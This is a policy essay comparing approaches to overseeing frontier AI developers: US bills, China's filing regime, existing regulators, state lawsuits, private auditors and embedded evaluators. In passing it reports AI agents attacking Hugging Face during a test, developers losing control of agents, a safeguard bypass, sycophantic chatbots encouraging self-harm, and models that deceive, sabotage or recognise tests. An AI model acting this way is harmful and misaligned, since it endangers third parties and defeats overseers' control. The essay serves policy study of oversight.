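The incidents of summer 2026 renewed interest in the subject. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to the Senate that the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards. They also asked for independent examination of models both before developers use them internally and before release.

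On 29 September Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
- Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place.
- They would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release.
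- They would have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner needed the consent of every senator, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws.

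Giving the board access 45 days before release would change how developers work. If Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the date on its system card, it would have had to give the board access by 21 February, three days before its own staff got an early version. Anthropic would have had to release the model later or give officials a less finished version. Requiring access is weaker than requiring a licence, because a developer can meet an access requirement by handing over the model. Power over a dangerous model would come mainly from the board's standards.

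Warner's earlier bill, from July, would have given the National Security Agency 21 days to test a model. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that developers would have had to hand over the weights and the software needed to run them, but could have released the model even if the agency had not finished testing.

Other proposals would allow the government to stop a model outright. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic proposed a narrower bill that would let the Department of Commerce stop a model only if 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports. Senator Bernie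 Sanders went furthest, with a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

### China's filing system

China already requires approval for many AI services. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the requirement covers most public chatbots.

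The company first tests its own service or pays another firm to test it. A technical standard issued by a national committee in February 2024 lists 31 risks and describes how to test for them. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

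The company then sends its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials there review the file and test the service themselves, then pass the file to the national office, which makes the final decision and publishes a list of accepted services. A company that builds its product on a model on the list can use a simpler local registration. By the end of 2024 the list had 302 services, 238 of them added that year.

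China has shown that a government can check hundreds of AI services before release without halting the industry. But the checks mostly concern what a chatbot writes, such as banned political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass and still be good at breaking into computer networks. The measures also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. And because the standard's pass marks are public, companies can train their models to meet them, which is the kind of gaming that supervisors with discretion are supposed to prevent.

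### Discretion without accountability

Officials who can act on their own judgement can also act arbitrarily. Wills accepts this and lists tension with the rule of law among the drawbacks of supervision, along with uncertainty for companies about how to comply and the risk that officials become too deferential to the industry.

A recent order illustrates the critics' fears. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which it later described as a narrow way of getting past the models' safeguards. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it had to switch off both models worldwide. The department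 and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days.

The department was using a rarely invoked power, not supervising Anthropic in Wills's sense. Supporters of continuous supervision could argue that a permanent team would have known about the problem with users' nationality and warned against the order. But a supervisor with broad discretion and no duty to give reasons could make the same kind of decision.

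Legislators can limit such powers. The Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, or even its internal use, if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. These limits might have made little difference in June, because a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and could have covered all 18 days. To suspend the models for more than 45 days, the department would have had to explain in writing why a narrow gap in the safeguards threatened a catastrophe.

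Written findings may also make companies less open with supervisors if every conversation could end up in a public document. Wills wants supervisors to be able to start with a private, informal conversation. The FRONTIER Act requires a written finding only for a final order, so supervisors can still give informal advice before issuing one.

### Small firms and delay

Critics also worry that licences protect the companies that already have them. A large developer can afford lawyers and a department to deal with officials, while a start-up may give up. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose setting the spending threshold high enough to exclude small companies, which would also free the government's few experts to focus on the companies that matter most. But Wills warns that the scope of supervision tends to expand over time, so a start-up that is exempt today may not stay exempt.

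Delay is harder to avoid. If a developer has to wait for approval and the authority is short of staff, a useful model may be held back for months. If the law sets a deadline instead, the developer can release the model when time runs out, even if testing is unfinished. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem about a proposed framework that would require every frontier developer to submit to an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The strength of the check would therefore depend on how many tests CAISI could carry out in time.

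The Romney bill favoured developers on this point, with a presumption of approval. That protects companies from delays, but it also means an overwhelmed office will approve models it has hardly examined. Continuous supervision could shorten the wait, because a team that has followed a model since training began would have less to check at the end.

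## Existing regulators and prosecutors, without a new AI authority

Bank supervisors, medicines agencies, privacy authorities and public prosecutors already have the laws, budgets and staff that a licensing board for AI developers would need before it could examine its first model. Some lawyers and policymakers would therefore leave AI to these bodies and change the law only to fill gaps.

### Rules for uses instead of models

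The argument for relying on existing regulators is that harm occurs where a model is used. A bank that uses a language model to decide who gets a loan might turn people down because of their race, and a solicitor who uses the same model to draft a contract might rely on a court case that the model made up. An authority that examined only the model would not see the loan applicants or the contract. A bank supervisor knows how to check lending decisions for discrimination, and can demand the bank's records and punish the bank. The law on lending applies whether the bank used a clerk or a language model.

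*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why rules aimed at the models themselves tend to work badly. Earlier AI systems usually did one job, such as screening tenants. An evaluator could compare the system's predictions with what tenants later did, test it on the kind of applications it would receive, and expect another evaluator to get the same result. With a general-purpose model, evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and a good score is weak evidence of how the model will perform once a company has adapted it.

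Wang and colleagues call rules for the model itself, such as compute thresholds, "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" because the uses of AI have so little in common. A threshold misses harmful systems that need little compute, and it could cover a harmless climate model. Companies can also design their systems to fall outside a technical definition. When the EU's rules on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer.

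They recommend that regulators aim most rules at the uses of AI and their consequences. They would allow rules on the technology itself only as a last resort, when a risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology, rules on use cannot deal with it, and the benefits of regulating outweigh the costs. Their main candidate for such rules is catastrophic harm, such as the use of AI to make a biological weapon. Even there, they want regulators to find out which existing controls AI weakens, since an attacker would still need biological materials and a laboratory.

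They also would not exempt developers from responsibility for what others do with a model, since developers control it and few customers can do without them. The paper is a good argument for leaving loans and contracts to existing regulators, but a much weaker one for leaving the most capable models unsupervised.

### Italy's privacy authority

Before the EU had an AI law, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used a privacy law that does not mention language models to change OpenAI's conduct within weeks. Ten days after a data breach on 20 March 2023, it issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban and ordered changes. ThePrint reported that ChatGPT returned after OpenAI had dealt with several of the complaints, including one about users' right to refuse the use of their data for training.

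The Garante did not fine OpenAI until November 2024, when it imposed a €15 million penalty and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first establishing a legal basis for using personal data. It also found that OpenAI had not reported the breach to it, had explained its use of data poorly, had no system for checking users' ages and had not properly carried out a campaign the Garante ordered in 2023. OpenAI replied that the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the period.

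By then OpenAI had a subsidiary in Ireland. Under the GDPR, a company with its main EU establishment in one country is supervised mainly by that country's data protection authority. The Irish authority became OpenAI's lead supervisor on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had formally notified the company of the alleged violations. The Garante sent Ireland the files on ongoing violations and kept the files on those it considered finished.

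On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the fine. The judge held that a case still under way must move to the new lead authority, even if the violations have ended. That settled the case, so she did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models on personal data, and the question was still open three years after the emergency order. National authorities can still take provisional measures when people need urgent protection. The Garante could therefore act as fast as it did in 2023, but it would normally have to leave any fine to the Irish regulator.

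The Garante used its emergency powers again in January 2025, against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It had asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected and whether they trained models on it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. DeepSeek could not use the defence that had worked for OpenAI, because it had no establishment in the EU and so no lead authority. But its main models had open weights, so people in Italy could still run them on their own computers.

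Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its model can make up facts. It closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings, which may make users more careful but do not make the model more accurate.

### State attorneys general against OpenAI

US state attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, can sue companies for deceiving consumers. In February 2025 their national association named consumer protection, children's privacy and data protection laws as the main tools for AI products, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. Kentucky then brought the first state action against an AI chatbot, Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

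Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state treats ChatGPT as a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Eleven days later, New York served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. Harvey (2026) calls this the broadest state investigation of an AI company so far in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Texas has also sued.

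Eight more states filed suits on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and, in some cases, encouraged users to harm themselves or others, while OpenAI misled the public about its safety. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages. Some also ask for limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that these are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

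OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The company may already have fixed some of the problems. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. But in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of that version's protections did not work as intended.

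In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The attack began in an internal test, so responding to it took the attorneys general further from ordinary consumer protection. On 3 August, 15 of them sent Altman a letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), demanding that OpenAI preserve its records and stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely.

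California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. About 700 agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. The complaint also states that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

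OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

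The California case is still the best evidence that existing offices can obtain internal information from a developer without a new AI authority. The Attorney General served a subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later, with figures that the public had not seen. But the investigation started after the attack, and the fines may be small for a company of OpenAI's size. California's Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted misled users instead, the total could be far larger.

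The larger threat to OpenAI is an order to change how it works. In August, Meta agreed to strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. A similar settlement could change ChatGPT for users everywhere, but the parties would negotiate it privately, and no technical authority would judge whether the changes were the right ones.

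The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but the states filed them separately (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). If the cases do not settle, judges in different states could give conflicting orders about the same model. Attorneys general also choose whom to sue, and most of them are elected politicians. Seven of the eight who sued in October are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). California's attorney general is a Democrat, so concern about OpenAI crosses party lines, but a prosecutor facing an election may choose to sue the best-known company rather than the most dangerous one.

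### Disclosure laws in California and New York

State legislatures have also given existing offices new laws to enforce. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will prevent catastrophic risks from their models. The law defines these as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must follow their framework and may not make misleading statements about it. The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

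California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state did not set up an AI regulator to administer these rules.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also goes further than California's law by providing for an AI office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

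A complaint in February 2026 showed how much SB 53 depends on a company's own wording. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards to prevent models with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without those safeguards.

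OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded its framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged having no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relying on indirect ones. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release, and that the company could not prove the model lacked autonomy when an earlier, weaker one already led the rankings for autonomous work.

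The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding appears to have followed. The Midas Project has the better argument on timing, because a safety rule gives little protection if the company can wait until the day it releases the model to explain what it meant. But even if the group had won, OpenAI could have rewritten the sentence before its next release and complied with the law without adding a safeguard. Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, described SB 53 as setting a very low floor.

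When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the title page of its complaint cited the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The two cited laws are broader than SB 53, so a prosecutor can call an incident an unfair business practice without connecting it to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Unfair Competition Law also bans any "unlawful" practice, so prosecutors can use it to sue over breaches of other statutes.

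### Britain's sector regulators

Britain's national policy is to rely on existing regulators. A 2023 government white paper set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and asked regulators to apply them within their own fields. The government did not create an AI regulator. In 2024 a new government promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, then postponed them. The UK AI Security Institute tests models but cannot give developers orders.

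A British company that uses AI answers to its existing regulators. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, July 2026) examines how this works under the rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, can hold named senior managers responsible for their part of the business. If a bank's chatbot gives customers misleading advice, the FCA can question the manager in charge without needing a law on chatbots.

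This approach leaves gaps where existing law does not fit a product. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, began investigating the social network X after people used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of others without their consent. The following month Ofcom said it could not investigate such images made with the separate Grok service, although the model and the harm were the same, because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. The privacy regulator opened its own investigation into X and Grok's developer, xAI, and the government promised to extend the Act to all AI chatbots. Regulators and ministers responded within weeks, but only after people had made the images.

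OpenAI's internal tests had even less connection to any regulated sector. They involved no bank, patient or broadcaster, and OpenAI was not yet selling one of the models it was testing. Prosecutors with general powers could act after the attack on Hugging Face, but no sector regulator had a reason to inspect the test environment beforehand.

### Flaws in the underlying model

Suppose twenty banks use the same model to look for fraud, and it wrongly flags customers with foreign names. A financial regulator can order each bank to stop using the model, test it again or find another supplier. It usually cannot order the developer to correct the model, because the developer is not a bank. A hospital that uses the model to check insurance claims may have the same problem, and the health regulator would have to discover it separately.

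British law offers a partial remedy by letting the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Financial regulators can then set rules for the services that supplier provides to banks. A supplier whose model treats some customers unfairly might never meet the test for designation, and the rules would not protect hospital patients.

Courts face a similar difficulty when people sue after an injury. In US product liability law, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the final product. As Wang and colleagues explain, this rule depends on a court being able to tell the component from the product. Once a company trains a model further on its own data, nobody can cleanly separate the company's work from the developer's. Judges would have to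 trace each change and its effects, which would make cases longer and more expensive.

### Firms that use autonomous AI

Sector regulation also assumes that a firm's staff understand the risks of their work and can control them. Reed and colleagues argue that autonomous AI undermines both assumptions. The user of an AI agent sets a goal, but the agent chooses how to reach it. It may use other agents and carry out transactions without anyone's approval.

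A bank might tell an AI agent to reduce a backlog of complaints and later find that it had closed difficult cases without answering them. The manager did not choose that method and may not have foreseen it. Asking the agent for its reasons might not help, since a language model can give a plausible explanation that is unrelated to how it reached its decision.

The bank may also lack information that other companies have. A developer knows many of a model's weaknesses but not how the bank will use it. Another company may adapt the model and introduce new weaknesses without noticing. Each may keep what it knows confidential, and some faults arise only when the parts work together. The FCA's own Mills Review of AI in retail finance (2026) recognises that regulators may be unable to tell who was responsible for a decision that a firm delegated to AI.

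Reed and colleagues would still hold the bank mainly responsible, but would give developers and other suppliers duties that match their knowledge, control and contribution to the risk. They also want regulators to take a more active part, because examining a firm's conduct after an agent has acted does little to manage the risks. Microsoft paid for the research, but the proposal would bring suppliers such as Microsoft under more regulation, so the funding gives little reason to doubt it.

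The proposal would, however, make relying on existing bodies less simple. The financial, health, privacy and communications regulators would each have to ask the developer how its model fails, and each would need people who could understand the answer.

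## Private auditors under public oversight

Many professional testers of frontier models work for small private groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Some researchers want governments to rely on such groups for the technical work of checking developers. The state would decide what the checks must achieve and who may carry them out.

### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this arrangement in 2019 and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures lack the knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that companies left to regulate themselves don't answer to voters. In their system, the government would require AI companies to buy oversight from a government-licensed private regulator. The government would set the goals, and the private regulators would compete to find the best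 way to meet them.

Suppose a government limits how many accidents a fleet of delivery drones may cause. One private regulator might attack the drones' software to find weaknesses, and another might monitor every flight. The government could count the accidents and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients kept exceeding the limit, without needing to know which method was better.

This is harder with the most capable AI models. The worst accidents would be rare, so a careless regulator could have a clean record for years. The government would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which takes some of the expertise it hoped not to need.

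### Ball's certification proposal

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, builds on Hadfield and Clark's work but makes the system voluntary. Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies instead of models, describes a bargain between developers and the state:

1. The government authorises several private bodies to certify frontier developers.
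2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of them and shows that it takes more care than the law would otherwise demand.
3. In return, the developer gets protection from tort claims, which are private lawsuits over injury or loss, when a customer misuses its models.
4. The government oversees the certifiers and withdraws its authorisation from any that are too lax.

If a criminal used a certified developer's model to defraud 10,000 people, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. Developers would still be liable for harm they themselves caused. Ball thinks OpenAI should probably be liable, for example, if one of its models escaped from a test environment and started defrauding people. The attack on Hugging Face fifteen months later was a similar case. Certification would not shield developers from consumer protection law either, so California could still have sued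 OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law.

Ball defends the protection by comparing AI with the telephone network and the electricity grid. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone. He also thinks lawsuits are a poor way to make developers careful. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and lawyers and administration take about half the money.

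The bargain attracts only developers that fear being sued. A company that expects to win in court has little reason to pay for an audit, even though it may need one most. Fraud victims would also be worse off, because a criminal rarely has enough money to repay 10,000 people.

Competition between certifiers is another risk, because a developer could choose the least demanding one. Ball's answer is that lax certifiers would risk losing their authorisation. That deters them only if officials can recognise a weak audit, so the government would still need some experts, though fewer than if it examined every developer itself.

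### Expertise, money and trust

Ball expects private bodies to keep up with AI better than a public agency can. Developers update their models almost weekly, while government agencies are usually slow to adopt new technology. He also thinks nobody can oversee AI well without using it. A private certifier could start using a new model to search test records soon after its release, while an agency might still be waiting for permission to buy it.

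Ball also doubts that legislators would pay for a good regulator. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips, often has support from both parties. Yet Congress has underfunded it, and its computer systems are outdated. Ball thinks philanthropists would fund private bodies more generously.

Developers may also be more open with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use the information against them. They may need such a body to share safety findings with each other, because direct exchanges between competitors can break antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already passes some information between them.

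Finally, Ball worries that a single regulator would give every group threatened by AI one place to lobby. Lawyers, for example, might ask it to require a licensed lawyer to check any legal document an AI model writes. Ball thinks competing private bodies would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Ball's case is weaker on expertise than on money and technology. He concedes that fixed pay scales and slow hiring can hinder a government, but he does not consider recruitment a problem unique to government, because the British and US AI safety institutes had managed to hire able people.

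### What a serious audit needs

Miles Brundage and colleagues describe a more demanding kind of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors would use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers would know how rigorous an audit was. At the lowest level, auditors would examine a system for a limited time, while at the highest they would check the company continuously, with methods meant to work even if it tries to deceive them.

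Without such levels, a company could describe a week of testing and a year of close inspection in the same words.

An audit's scope matters as much as its length. Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because dangers can arise during internal use and models may recognise a test. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every use of the model. Apollo Research does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test, supports it.

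An audit can cover a company instead of a model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers shared their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not anyone was releasing a model. But the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

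Auditors can find serious problems by reviewing documents alone. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey's small sample and imprecise questions made it weak evidence.

Auditors also need to question staff, because documents contain only what somebody chose to write down. "They tell you what you're missing," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

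### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them with the supervisors that some banks have on their premises (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

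The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Its six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions. It also works with Accenture and SecureBio, and gives evaluators other than METR less access and less freedom to publish.

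METR had already studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

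METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check most of the reasoning behind its conclusions about risk. Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a note at the top. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

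An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was done under weaker terms. Under those terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three METR reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's own report, so they had few secrets to reveal. Auditors with deeper access learn more that a company wants to keep confidential, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open the company has been.

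### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower, and each covers a particular subject.

| Assessor | What it examines | Agreed work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
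| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

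OpenAI keeps considerable control over the work. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

Conversations with staff are also restricted. NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This rule, quoted from Apollo's announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), protects OpenAI from rumours but makes it hard to use an employee's account of something the company would prefer not to confirm.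 Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read the messages OpenAI staff send each other on Slack.

OpenAI can ask the assessors to delay publication or redact confidential information. It may not ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable. Transluce has also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report would leave out, for example, a finding that such a model was deceiving its testers. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

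The assessors did win the right to explain these limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. OpenAI can still refuse requests for access, but Transluce will report which ones were refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

As of early December, the assessors do not appear to have published any findings from these pilots. Apollo's and Transluce's work will continue into 2027, so it is too early to tell how often OpenAI will use its rights. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. But Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Judging by the terms announced so far, Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI has chosen good assessors but has not yet kept Altman's promise.

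### What a statutory audit would add

When the law requires a company to have its accounts audited, it normally gives the auditor the right to see the books and question staff. The company cannot edit the auditor's opinion, and a public body can discipline an auditor who does poor work. METR and the assessors at OpenAI, by contrast, have only the rights the companies agreed to give them. They do not hold a government licence for this work, and an unfavourable report does not oblige the developer to change anything. When METR found in May that Anthropic's risk report did not support its conclusion, Anthropic could lawfully have ignored the finding.

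Gyges goes further and argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. He points to METR's small staff, its social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic's power to withdraw whatever authority METR has. Anthropic does have that power, but published reports can still put some pressure on a company. According to NPR, METR's November report led people in the field to call for new regulation.

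One of the companies' two main reasons for the limits is confidentiality. Anthropic says that some of the information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. That is a good reason to withhold the information from the public but a weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator, since bank supervisors already handle confidential files. Under a public scheme, the authority overseeing the auditors could read the unredacted report and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

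The other reason is that the work is new. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) noted that nobody had settled what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for such work.

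The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, on the conditions evaluators need, and Transluce will use it to describe the terms it worked under. Companies that signed the White House Accord in September have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but each can still negotiate its own terms. A government that licensed auditors could set minimum terms for access and publication, and an auditor that accepted less would risk losing its licence.

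## Voluntary agreements and government testing institutes

To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to know which details are dangerous, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives this as one reason the British government created its own testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, test models under agreements that developers can refuse.

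### The case for cooperation

Supporters of voluntary agreements argue that companies tell a partner more than they tell a prosecutor. A company's lawyers tend to provide only what a subpoena requires, since anything extra could come up in a lawsuit. An engineer has less reason to withhold information from a tester who cannot fine the company and may help it. The AI Security Institute offers such help. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists strengthening developers' systems as one of two purposes of the work, alongside informing governments.

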